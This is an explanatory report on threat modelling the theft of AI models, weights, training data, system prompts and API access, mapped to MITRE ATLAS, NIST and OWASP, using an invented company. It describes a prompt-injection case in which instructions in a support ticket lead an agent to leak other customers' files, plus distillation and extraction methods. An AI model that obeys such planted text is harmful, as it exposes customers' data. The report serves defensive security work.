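# Model extraction, data exfiltration and model access as attacker goals in threat modelling

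## What a threat model is and what can be taken from an AI system

A threat model is a structured account of what someone could attack in a system, who would attack it and why, how they would do it, and what the owner does about it. Security engineers write them for banking sites, phones and office networks, and now for AI systems. A trained AI model is an unusual thing to guard because it is expensive to make and cheap to copy, and its owner usually earns money by letting strangers use it. Some attackers want a copy of the model, some want the data behind it, and some only want to run it.

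### Writing a threat model

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners in 2020, sums up the method. A team that follows it asks four questions: what it is building, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether the work was good enough. According to Tufts University, Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen, first set out these questions in his earlier book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*.

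Answering the first question requires an inventory, which course material from the University of Wisconsin divides into users, components that act, data, and trust boundaries. A trust boundary, such as a bank's login page, is where the owner's control stops and someone else decides what comes across. For theft, the second question splits into what is valuable, who wants it, and how they could get to it.

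The Threat Modeling Manifesto says that anyone who cares about a system's security should do threat modelling, and it lists reliance on a lone "hero" modeller among the habits to avoid. This advice is practical at an AI company, where the engineer who knows where the weight files are stored seldom decides what the API returns, and neither may know what the contracts promise about customers' data. The manifesto also warns against focusing so much on adversaries, assets or techniques that the rest of the system is overlooked. A threat model about theft runs that risk. For example, an intruder who can copy a model's files may also be able to alter them, and a list of things worth stealing would not include that threat.

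### How a company stores, serves and queries a model

A language model consists of an architecture and weights. The weights (or parameters) are a very long list of numbers, and the architecture specifies how to combine them with an input. To train the model, the developer repeatedly runs text (the training data) through it, measures how badly it predicted what came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The finished model runs without the training data, but its weights retain traces of it. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects experiments in which researchers recovered training passages word for word.

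The weights are stored as ordinary files. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model, so most commercial developers keep the weights private and sell the model's answers instead. They load the weights into the memory of a cluster of machines, and customers use an inference API to send text to those machines and get text back.

Each query goes through the same steps. Software cuts the customer's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns them into a list of numbers, *h*, whose length is the model's hidden dimension. It then multiplies *h* by a last matrix of weights, *W*:

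*z* = *W h*

The result, *z*, contains one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The server picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. Customers often see only the chosen tokens. Some interfaces also return probabilities, so customers learn more about the model from each query. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "query access" to mean the ability to send queries and receive predictions, with or without confidence scores.

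The developer of an application built on a model usually adds a system prompt before the customer's text. The system prompt gives instructions about tone, task and limits, and the customer does not normally see it. Many applications also look up relevant documents and add them to the input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An agent takes actions as well, such as opening files or running commands. The system prompt, the documents and the data an agent handles are all outside the weights, and all of them can be sensitive.

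Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the architecture and the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and works through queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for example when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since they need only the interface that the owner provides for normal use. Defenders still study the white-box case because it shows how well the system resists the strongest adversary it could face. This case is also more likely than it sounds, because an employee with the right permissions or an outsider who has stolen the weights already has most of that knowledge.

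### What an attacker may want

Stealing the weights is the most complete form of theft. A thief who has them can run the model without paying the owner, free of the owner's limits and logging, and can train it further to remove its refusals. A model of several hundred gigabytes will not run on a laptop, so the most likely thieves of a leading developer's weights are states and rival companies, which have the hardware and would save the most. In *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, Eidson quotes Charles Clancy of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, as saying that an adversary who can replicate a valuable system quickly and at a fraction of its cost gains a great competitive advantage. Clancy had in mind competition between nations as much as between firms. A criminal without a data centre might still try to sell the files or demand a ransom for them.

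Data is a looser category. It includes the system prompt, the files and databases that an application connects to the model, and the training data, some of which the model can reproduce. Criminals want personal details that they can sell or use for fraud. Zhao and colleagues report that email addresses and phone numbers are particularly easy to extract from a model, apparently because their format is distinctive. Competitors have more use for a carefully assembled dataset or a system prompt that took months to get right. The main victim may be someone other than the model's owner, such as a customer whose medical file leaks through a support tool.

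An attacker can also copy a model's abilities without touching its files, by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. This is distillation without permission. Zhao and colleagues describe this attacker by black-box access to the target and a query budget, which is the number of queries the attacker can make. The attackers who want a model's abilities are mostly other AI developers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI said AI companies based in China were distilling leading American models. Such accusations were already common a year earlier, when Zhao and colleagues noted that some of the specific claims were in dispute. A threat model can include this attack without settling those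 disputes, because the method needs no break-in and rivals have an obvious reason to use it.

Finally, an attacker may want to use the model without wanting to own it. Some steal a customer's key or open accounts under false names. Others pay for access and then ask for things that the owner forbids. The evidence on who does this is fairly direct, because the companies that run models can see it. In *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*, Davison (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That number is a minimum, because it includes only the accounts that one company caught. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's Gemini and of other companies' tools. In *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI*, Jones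 (2026) reports that both criminals and hackers with links to states are adopting automation and AI agents to find victims and get past defences.

Weight theft tends to be the worst of these outcomes, though not necessarily the most likely. A thief who has the weights can also use the model and its abilities, and can search it for training data without query limits or monitoring. A copy made by distillation, by contrast, contains none of the original's weights and may be much less capable, and a stolen key stops working when the owner cancels it.

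Researchers also belong on the list of attackers, although they mean no harm. They extract weights and training data to find out whether it is possible, and usually publish the method. One team recovered exact training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the result is now a standard reference for anyone trying to do the same to newer models. Defenders should assume that competent criminals can repeat any published method.

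### ATT&CK and ATLAS

Most of the vocabulary that defenders share for describing attacks comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do inside computer networks. A tactic is the reason for a step, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is the way of carrying it out. The catalogue began as a spreadsheet. Adam Pennington, who leads the project, recalls in MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense* that the attacking and defending teams in MITRE's exercises had no common way to talk about what they had done. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, date the first model to September 2013 and the public release to May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part for business networks has grown to 227 techniques under 15 tactics, with new entries on AI. Strom and colleagues warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist,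 since no organisation can realistically cover every technique.

MITRE ATLAS does the same job for attacks on AI systems. Microsoft and MITRE released the first version, called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, in October 2020 with 11 other organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch, according to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). It took its present name in spring 2021. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has 16 tactics, and 14 of them correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI. The techniques include steps taken well before any break-in, such as reading research papers that the target's own staff have published.

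NIST is revising its taxonomy, the other common reference. It released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks against agents, on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026). Readers searching the draft will need the term "SI", for "Super Intelligence", which replaces the 2025 edition's "AI".

### Larkmoor, an invented company

Larkmoor is an invented company with convenient numbers. It trains one large language model and sells access to it through a public inference API.

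| Item | Figure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion | The weights of the model |
| Storage | 1 byte per parameter, 400 GB in total | What a thief would have to copy |
| Hidden dimension | 12,288 | The length of *h* |
| Vocabulary | 100,000 tokens | The number of logits at each step |
| Last matrix, *W* | 100,000 × 12,288, or about 1.23 billion weights | Roughly 0.3% of the model |
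| Public API | 1 million accounts | Everyone with query access |

Larkmoor stores each version of the weights in an internal model registry, and the serving machines fetch their copies from it. The company also runs a support agent, which uses the same model with a separate system prompt. The agent answers customers' tickets and can open customer files to do so.

The weights therefore exist in at least two places, the registry and the memory of the serving machines, and at 400 GB they fit on a single portable drive. Larkmoor's sensitive data is more scattered. The training set is in storage, some of it can be recovered from the model, and the agent can reach the customer files. Every answer reveals a little of the model's abilities. Larkmoor cannot prevent this without closing the business, so it can only limit how much each answer reveals and how many answers one customer may have. An attacker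 who wants to use the model can do so through any of the million accounts. If one account in ten thousand belonged to an attacker, Larkmoor would have a hundred such accounts, and their first queries would not need to look unusual.

A first drawing of the system would mark three trust boundaries. The first is between the internet and the API. The second is between the serving machines and the registry, where engineers can use familiar tools such as permissions, network rules and logs. The third, between a customer's ticket and the agent's instructions, is much weaker because both reach the model as one piece of text. Someone who writes instructions into a ticket may get the agent to follow them, which is called prompt injection. At Larkmoor, this could give one customer another customer's files without anyone breaking into a server.

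## Naming the attacker's goal in the standard frameworks

Larkmoor's engineers could describe the ticket attack as somebody writing instructions into a support ticket and getting back another customer's files. Standard names help when the engineers want to compare the attack with another company's incident report, or check that an outside tester covered the same attacks. Most of those names come from three organisations, which sort attacks differently. MITRE sorts the techniques in ATLAS by the attacker's reason for taking a step. NIST sorts attacks by what the victim loses. OWASP sorts them by the weakness that the attacker exploits. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks.) Model theft therefore appears under a different heading in each.

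### The tactics that matter for theft

The July 2026 release of ATLAS (MITRE, 2026) lists 16 tactics in this order: Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, AI Model Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, AI Attack Staging, Command and Control, Exfiltration, and Impact. A threat model about theft must distinguish six of them.

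| Position | Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do | Example at Larkmoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | AI Model Access | Gain some level of access to a model, from sending it inputs to knowing all its internals | Opening an API account |
| 5 | Execution | Run malicious code embedded in AI artifacts or software | Getting a serving machine to run a program hidden in a software package |
| 6 | Persistence | Keep a foothold through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions | Leaving a doctored version of the model in the registry |
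| 12 | Collection | Gather AI artifacts and related information | Copying the weight files into one folder |
| 15 | Exfiltration | Steal AI artifacts or information about the AI system | Sending that folder to an outside server |
| 16 | Impact | Manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in or destroy AI systems and data | Corrupting the weights so that answers get worse |

Attackers need not follow MITRE's tactics in order, though the order resembles the timeline of a break-in. Under AI Model Access (tactic 4), MITRE includes a technique called Full AI Model Access, and its description mentions an attacker who steals a model to study it offline. That attacker reaches Exfiltration (tactic 15) before gaining full access. A customer who copies a model through the API may go from tactic 4 to tactic 15 with very few steps in between.

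The labels also change over time. The ATLAS data file on MITRE's site is release 2026.07, and some of its entries have edits dated 31 July. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the project has moved to monthly releases, so a newer file could replace this one at any time. ATLAS had 15 tactics in September 2025, and MITRE added Lateral Movement that autumn. ATT&CK changes on a separate schedule, and in April 2026 MITRE split its Defense Evasion tactic, which is still a single tactic in ATLAS. Whoever writes a threat model should note which release its labels come from and check for a newer one at each review.

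### Access without a break-in

AI Model Access has no counterpart in ATT&CK because it covers people who never break in. A conventional intruder must gain a foothold inside the victim's network, a step both catalogues call Initial Access. Larkmoor's million account holders need no foothold, because they can learn about the model from its answers. Any one of them could copy much of what the model does, but ATT&CK alone would give Larkmoor no good name for the access they have.

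Under this tactic, MITRE lists four kinds of access. An attacker may query the model through its inference API, or reach it indirectly through a product built on it, such as Larkmoor's support agent. If the model takes input from cameras or other sensors, the attacker may change what those sensors record. The fourth kind is full access, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. An attacker can use several of these in one operation, for instance by practising on a stolen copy before attacking the live service through the API.

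MITRE treats access as a means to something else. Its definition covers attackers who want to gain information, develop attacks or feed data to the model, but not people who simply want to use the model. Other parts of the catalogue partly cover that goal. Under Resource Development, MITRE describes services that resell access to AI models, some of it from hijacked accounts. Under Impact, it lists Cost Harvesting, which means running up the victim's computing bill, but it expressly distinguishes this from using the victim's computing for the attacker's own purposes. The owner's loss could count as Financial Harm, also under Impact. None of these labels describes the goal of a criminal who steals a key to get useful answers from the model, so a company that sells access to a model has to write out that goal itself.

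### Theft, execution and persistence

Execution and Persistence both concern control over the victim's systems. MITRE uses Execution for techniques that run attacker-controlled code on a local or remote machine. Persistence techniques maintain the attacker's access, and in AI systems they often leave behind poisoned training data or an altered model.

Theft can happen without execution or persistence. A customer who copies Larkmoor's model through the API runs no code on Larkmoor's machines. An engineer who walks out with the weights on a portable drive needs no hidden foothold, because the company issued them a badge and a password. An attacker's paid account might stay open for years, which looks a little like persistence, but the attacker loses access when Larkmoor closes the account, and persistence techniques are meant to survive that kind of interruption.

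The distinction matters most after an incident. If an intruder has run code on a serving machine, Larkmoor can isolate and rebuild the machine. If the intruder has left a doctored model in the registry, Larkmoor can find and delete it, though that may take a while. But Larkmoor can't retrieve a stolen copy of the weights by changing its own systems, so an incident plan for theft needs to continue after the intruder has been removed.

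Language models make it harder to decide what counts as Execution. MITRE lists prompt injection there, although none of the attacker's code runs in the ticket attack. The model reads a paragraph and acts on it. I think that choice is defensible, because the paragraph controls what the agent does next, much as code would, and an agent with a command interpreter could then run real code.

The same entry describes prompt injection as a possible route of initial access, but MITRE lists it only under Execution. Injected text that stays in an agent's memory or document store has separate entries under Persistence.

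The ticket attack can involve six tactics in a single exchange. The attacker gains AI Model Access through a product by opening a ticket. The injected text and the agent's use of its file-opening tool both count as Execution, and MITRE also lists the tool use under Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. Fetching the other customer's file is Collection, and printing it in the reply is Exfiltration. A reviewer who recorded only "Execution: prompt injection" would capture how the attack starts but miss that customer files leave the company.

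### What the maturity labels mean

Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique a maturity label for the level of evidence behind it:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked on a realistic AI system in a demonstration or a red team exercise, in which testers play the attacker.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

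These are the labels in the July 2026 release for the techniques closest to theft.

| Technique | What the attacker does | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Model Inference API Access | Queries the model through its API | AI Model Access | Realized |
| AI-Enabled Product or Service | Reaches the model through a product | AI Model Access | Realized |
| Full AI Model Access | Obtains the architecture and parameters | AI Model Access | Demonstrated |
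| LLM Prompt Injection | Makes the model follow planted instructions | Execution | Realized |
| Discover LLM System Information: System Prompt | Learns the system prompt to understand the system | Discovery | Demonstrated |
| AI Artifact Collection | Gathers models, datasets and related records | Collection | Realized |
| Train Proxy via Replication | Trains an imitation to prepare an attack | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
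| Extract AI Model | Trains an imitation to have a copy | Exfiltration | Realized |
| Infer Training Data Membership | Works out whether a record was in the training data | Exfiltration | Feasible |
| Invert AI Model | Reconstructs training data from confidence scores | Exfiltration | Feasible |
| LLM Data Leakage | Prompts the model into revealing sensitive information | Exfiltration | Demonstrated |
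| Extract LLM System Prompt | Takes the system prompt as valuable property | Exfiltration | Feasible |
| Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Steals files by conventional hacking | Exfiltration | Realized |
| AI Intellectual Property Theft | Deprives the owner of the value of a model or dataset | Impact | Realized |

Each label covers a technique across all its targets, and one incident is enough for a technique to be labelled Realized, so the labels are not probabilities. The label on Extract AI Model is therefore not evidence that anyone has made a good copy of a model as large as Larkmoor's. Exfiltration via Cyber Means covers any AI artifact or useful information, so a stolen dataset would count just as stolen weights would.

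The label Feasible can also understate a risk. Membership inference, which Infer Training Data Membership describes, takes nothing away from the victim and may take only a few ordinary queries. If an attacker identified a hospital's patients this way, the hospital might never find out, and the label would not change if nobody noticed the attack.

Broad entries can also mislead, because their maturity label may not apply to every technique under them. Extract AI Model, Infer Training Data Membership and Invert AI Model all belong to a parent technique, Exfiltration via AI Inference API, which MITRE labels Realized although two of the three are only Feasible. Prompt injection is Realized as a whole, but the indirect form, in which a model picks up instructions from a document or website, is Demonstrated. A threat model should therefore cite the narrowest entry that fits. Cunningham and Dotter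 describe a filter on the ATLAS site that sorts techniques by maturity. It is useful for deciding what to read first, but low maturity is not a good reason to ignore a technique.

### One act under several headings

MITRE describes Train Proxy via Replication and Extract AI Model in almost the same words. In both, the attacker queries a model repeatedly, collects the answers into a dataset and trains another model to imitate the original. They differ in what the attacker wants the imitation for. In Train Proxy via Replication, the attacker looks for inputs that fool the proxy and then tries them on the original, so MITRE lists the technique under AI Attack Staging. In Extract AI Model, the attacker wants the copy itself, and the tactic is Exfiltration. If the attacker then uses the copy instead of paying the owner, AI Intellectual Property Theft also applies, under Impact.

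Larkmoor cannot see this difference in its logs. If one account sends 200,000 varied prompts in a month, its owner might be a rival developer, or a spammer trying to work out which messages a filter built on Larkmoor's model will let through. Their traffic could look much the same, but the damage would differ. The spammer needs an imitation that makes the same mistakes as the original on one narrow task, whereas the rival wants good answers on many tasks and has no use for the mistakes. An analyst who finds such traffic should record what the account did and leave the purpose open until there is evidence for it, such as who paid the bill.

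AI Intellectual Property Theft fits awkwardly under Impact. MITRE defines that tactic as manipulating, interrupting, eroding confidence in or destroying the victim's systems and data, and copying a model does none of these things. Larkmoor would lose sales, but its model would run exactly as before. MITRE accommodates the entry by placing it under External Harms, a technique that covers damage outside the system the attacker abused.

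System prompts have a similar problem. Extracting one to find a way past the model's restrictions belongs under Discovery, while extracting one for its commercial value belongs under Exfiltration. The two entries have different maturity labels, Demonstrated and Feasible, although the attacker may type the same request in both cases. MITRE could have used a single entry with two tactics, as it does for phishing, which counts as both Initial Access and Lateral Movement. Larkmoor can do this in its own records by keeping one line for each act and listing every label that applies.

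MITRE's description of Extract AI Model also covers only training an imitation of the model. Model extraction can also mean calculating some of the original's actual parameters from its answers, which gives the attacker real weights rather than an imitation. Extract AI Model is still the nearest label for this, so anyone using it in a threat model should state which of the two they mean.

### Whether a tactic is a goal

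A critic could object that the list of tactics mixes steps with final goals. Lateral Movement, for example, is only a means to a goal such as Exfiltration. Listing them side by side might lead a team to defend every step equally and overlook the attacker's goal.

MITRE describes a tactic as the "why" of a technique, or, in the wording that the reference page *MITRE ATLAS* reproduces, "the adversary's tactical objective: the reason for performing an action". This means the immediate reason. Someone sends Larkmoor 200,000 prompts to collect answers, collects the answers to train a model, and trains the model to sell a cheaper service. Each of these is a reason for the step before it, and a tactic need only capture one of them. Mixing steps and goals is therefore consistent with the definition. It also suits the catalogue's users, who often see one step of an attack and have to guess the rest.

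The objection still matters in threat modelling, because the attacker's ultimate reason determines how much they will spend and when they will be satisfied. MITRE mentions attackers following through on their end goal in its definition of Impact, and acknowledges in its definition of Exfiltration that stolen data may be valuable in itself or useful for a later operation. But the tactic is called Exfiltration in both cases, so the writer of a threat model still has to add why the attacker wants what is taken.

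### NIST's four objectives

In the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues start from four objectives an attacker may have against the system. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system reliably. An attack on integrity makes it produce wrong outputs, or outputs that serve the attacker. A privacy attack reveals restricted information about the training data, the model or other data that the system can reach. Misuse, which they add for generative models, means getting around the owner's restrictions on how the model is used.

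Model extraction is classed under privacy, alongside membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. This may surprise readers who associate privacy with people, and security engineers would more often call the property confidentiality. The grouping makes technical sense because in each case the attacker learns something from the model that its owner meant to withhold. But the label can lead a manager to send the whole subject to the data protection team, which will know how to handle a leaked medical record but may not know how to respond when a competitor copies the model.

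Vassilev and colleagues also point out that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who knows the weights and architecture can use stronger methods. NIST's scheme therefore does not remove the difficulty of telling steps from goals. Its clear advantage over a list of tactics is that it records the attacker's objective separately from the attacker's knowledge and capabilities. For example, the labels "privacy attack with query access" and "privacy attack with full knowledge of the model" show that two threats share an objective but differ in the attacker's access and knowledge.

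Unpaid use is again hard to place. Using a stolen key to produce forbidden material is plainly misuse, but using it to translate a novel breaks no content rule, reveals no secrets and leaves the service running for everyone else.

### How OWASP moved model theft

OWASP first published its top ten risks for applications built on language models in 2023, with a separate entry for Model Theft. The 2025 edition has no such entry. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes model theft as dropped, while SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions [2026]* describes it as merged into other categories. The 2025 list supports the second description, at least for theft through queries. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers model extraction through an API and "functional model replication", in which the attacker uses the model's answers to fine-tune another model.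 The same entry covers floods of requests and attacks that run up the victim's bill.

OWASP groups these threats because they share a weakness, which is that the application lets users make excessive and uncontrolled requests. The grouping is practical for developers because a single limit on requests per customer helps against request floods, runaway bills and large-scale copying of the model. The entry also recommends restricting the probabilities that an API returns, which is aimed more at model theft than at cost.

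The category has two gaps as a description of theft. First, someone who copies the weight files from Larkmoor's registry makes no requests to the model. OWASP does recommend access controls on model repositories in this entry, but a reader worried about stolen files is unlikely to look for them under "consumption". Second, a copying campaign spread over a hundred accounts may keep each within its quota. No single customer then consumes too much, and the harm comes from what the attacker later does with the answers.

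The current edition of OWASP's top 10 for LLM applications dates from 3 August 2026. According to OWASP (2026), hundreds of experts contributed to it, and it includes mappings to NIST and ATLAS. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection still ranks first. Sensitive information disclosure is second, and excessive agency (AI systems with too much power to act) is third. Model theft has not returned as a separate entry. Nine names carry over from 2025, and Hidden Context Exposure replaces System Prompt Leakage.

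Unbounded Consumption's rise from tenth place to sixth is weak evidence that model theft has become more common. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that OWASP rebuilt the entry around cost asymmetry, meaning requests that take little effort to send but a lot of compute to answer, and around the drain on reasoning models. The ranking also combines a vote with incident data, and by Invicti's account the two fully agreed only on Sensitive Information Disclosure. Anyone citing the 2026 entry for model extraction should check its wording rather than rely on the 2025 text.

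For Larkmoor's main concerns, the three schemes line up roughly as follows.

| What the attacker gets | ATLAS tactic | NIST objective | OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weight files | Exfiltration, then Impact | Privacy | None of its own since 2025 |
| An imitation trained on answers | AI Attack Staging or Exfiltration, then Impact | Privacy | Unbounded Consumption (2025) |
| Training data or customer files | Collection and Exfiltration | Privacy | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
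| The system prompt | Discovery or Exfiltration | Privacy | System Prompt Leakage (2025), Hidden Context Exposure (2026) |
| Use of the model at someone else's expense | AI Model Access, with any loss under Impact | Misuse, if it breaks the owner's restrictions | Unbounded Consumption |

### Writing a goal statement

Because the frameworks' headings differ and keep changing, a threat model should first state each goal in plain words and then add the labels. The statement should name the asset, the form in which the attacker gets it, the attacker's purpose, and the access needed. In the ticket attack, the asset is other customers' files. The attacker gets them as text in a reply and wants them for fraud. The access needed is the ability to submit a ticket to an agent that can open any customer's file.

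People most often leave out the form. "Steal the training data" could mean copying the whole dataset from storage, getting the model to recite a few passages, or learning that one patient's record was in the set. Storage permissions would stop the copying but not the other two. The purpose determines how much data the attacker needs. A blackmailer may need one record, while a competitor may need most of the dataset. Specifying the access needed lets Larkmoor identify which trust boundary to examine. It also exposes statements that nobody has thought through, because working out who could carry out an attack requires knowing what access it needs.

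Larkmoor's threat model could begin with these three statements:

1. A rival developer wants the abilities of Larkmoor's model, in the form of another model trained on its answers, in order to sell a competing service at lower cost. It needs query access through one or more API accounts.
2. A state-backed group wants the weights, in the form of a complete copy of the 400 GB of files, in order to run and retrain the model outside Larkmoor's control. It needs permission to read the registry, or control of serving machines that hold the weights in memory.
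3. A criminal wants the use of the model, in the form of answers charged to a customer's account, in order to write fraudulent messages without paying or giving a name. The criminal needs that customer's key.

Adding the ATLAS labels is now fairly mechanical. The rival's goal is labelled AI Model Inference API Access, Extract AI Model and AI Intellectual Property Theft. Weight theft is labelled Exfiltration via Cyber Means. Execution and Persistence may also apply to its steps, because an outsider might have to run code on a serving machine and keep access long enough to move 400 GB. For the criminal, Larkmoor can list Unsecured Credentials if the key was in a readable file, and Financial Harm for the customer's bill. If MITRE renames a tactic, Larkmoor will only have to change the labels. It will have to rewrite the access needed for weight theft if it moves the weights out of the registry.

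## Listing who can reach the model and what each kind of access allows

Each of Larkmoor's three goal statements ends with the access the attacker needs. To judge how likely the attacks are, Larkmoor has to know who has that access and who could get it. An access inventory lists every person, company and automated account that can reach the model, and what each can do with it.

### Making the inventory

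The trust boundary diagram is the easiest place to start. For each boundary, the team lists everyone who may cross it and records what they can send, what they get back, which limits and logs apply, who approved their access, and who can revoke it.

The inventory should count individual people rather than companies, because one company's access can extend to many employees. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies early access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the group at 40 companies and quotes David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, who estimated that thousands of people inside them probably had access.

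Omitting a group from the inventory can matter more than describing its access incorrectly. Anthropic runs classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these classifiers were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors test and rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so finding any misuse required searching the raw transcripts. Anthropic searched them and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it had not considered the platforms at all in its February 2026 risk report, and it later raised its estimate of the risk in that period from "very low" to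 "low". Anyone making an inventory should therefore check that the filters and logs actually run for each group, since policy documents will usually say that they do.

### The four kinds of access in ATLAS

ATLAS's four techniques under AI Model Access are useful headings for the inventory, because they differ in how much the attacker controls and sees.

Someone with access to the inference API can choose every word of the input, repeat a query with small changes, and automate this. The inventory should record exactly what the API returns to each account, including any probabilities, because some customers may have older or special interfaces that others have forgotten.

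Someone who reaches the model through a product has less control. The developer's system prompt comes first, the product may cut or reject long inputs, and the user may not know which model the product uses. But a product can often reach things the bare model cannot. MITRE notes that AI agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. At Larkmoor, for example, API customers cannot open each other's files, but the support agent can open any of them.

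Attackers with full access to a model can prepare their attacks offline. MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* points out that the owner will struggle to detect this preparation. Some attackers gain part of this access without stealing anything. Many organisations train a public model further on private data, so an attacker can study the public original. Others leave datasets or model files in cloud storage that anyone can open. An inventory therefore needs a line for "anyone on the internet", even if the team expects to leave it empty.

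The fourth technique is access to the physical environment, which is more useful for deceiving a model than for stealing it. If a car park uses a model to read number plates, a driver can slowly query it by holding up printed plates and watching whether the barrier rises. If the driver could not see the barrier, a printed plate might still fool the model, but the driver would learn nothing about it.

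### The people and systems behind them

Customers are the largest group, but the model's owner may not know who all of them are. A reseller buys access in bulk and sells it on, so the owner may see a single busy account that serves thousands of users. The reseller can also read the prompts and answers that pass through its systems. A cloud partner may run the model on its own machines, so its administrators may be able to access the weights.

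Owners can demand records from these partners. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic keeps all traffic to those two models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, overriding earlier agreements to keep nothing. The rule lets Anthropic investigate misuse that a partner might not notice. It also creates a large store of customers' conversations, so anyone who can read them belongs in the inventory too.

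Staff and contractors often have access that customers lack, such as to unreleased or unfiltered models. Automated accounts are easier to overlook. A training pipeline (the chain of programs that prepares data and trains the model) needs permission to read the dataset and write new weights, and it keeps that permission when the engineer who set it up leaves. MITRE names model registries, experiment trackers, notebooks and training pipelines among the systems that intruders may move towards once inside. Each may have its own list of permitted users, so checking the systems themselves is more reliable than using the personnel department's list of employees.

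Access is hardest to withdraw when a copy of the model is on a customer's device, such as a phone or a car. The owner has the device, with the weights on it, and can spend as long as they like trying to extract them. Encryption may slow them down, but the device has to decrypt the weights to run the model. A company that ships models this way should assume a determined customer can obtain the weights.

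### What each level makes possible

The next table shows whether each level of access lets an attacker achieve each of the four goals. "Possible" means the access is enough by itself. "Costly" means the attacker also needs many queries, a second attack or expensive hardware. "Impossible" means there is no known way to achieve the goal with that access alone.

| Level of access | Weights | Data | Abilities | Use |
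|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing what a sensor records | Impossible | Impossible | Costly, if the attacker can see the result | Impossible, beyond triggering the system |
| Using a product built on the model | Impossible | Possible, for whatever the product can open | Costly | Possible, within the product's task |
| Querying the inference API | Impossible in full | Costly, and only fragments of training data | Costly | Possible |
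| Passing on other customers' traffic | Impossible in full | Possible, for their prompts and answers | Costly, though others pay for many of the answers | Possible |
| Controlling a machine that runs the model | Costly | Possible, for live requests | Costly | Possible |
| Reading the weight files | Possible | Costly, and only fragments of training data | Possible | Costly, because the thief needs hardware |
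| Controlling the training pipeline | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The entry reads "impossible in full" because some attacks can calculate a small part of the weights from a model's answers. "Costly" covers anything from a few hundred dollars to many millions, so the team needs to estimate the cost wherever the term appears. Attackers can also combine levels of access. Someone who starts with a support ticket might get an agent to run code and then take over a serving machine, moving down three rows of the table in one attack.

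### Stolen keys

Larkmoor's rival developer wants access to the model only to collect answers, while the criminal with a stolen key wants the access itself. One way to tell these goals apart is to ask what the attacker would still have if Larkmoor closed the account today. The rival would keep every answer it had collected, but the criminal would need another key.

The accounting firm KPMG describes a three-person development team in Mexico that usually paid Google Cloud $180 a month. Thieves who stole the team's API key ran up more than $82,000 in charges for Gemini Pro models in 48 hours, and the team faced possible bankruptcy. If the thieves spent at an even rate, about $1,700 an hour, a cap at ten times the usual monthly bill would have stopped them in just over an hour.

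Larger companies can lose more. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, has responded to cases in which exposed keys led to nearly a million dollars in charges before the victim contained the theft. The thieves began using the keys within minutes to supply "transfer stations", grey-market services that sell access to leading models at a fraction of the retail price. Many of the buyers are developers who want lower prices, though some transfer stations also provide answers for distillation. The operator may send buyers' prompts to a worse model or search them for sensitive data.

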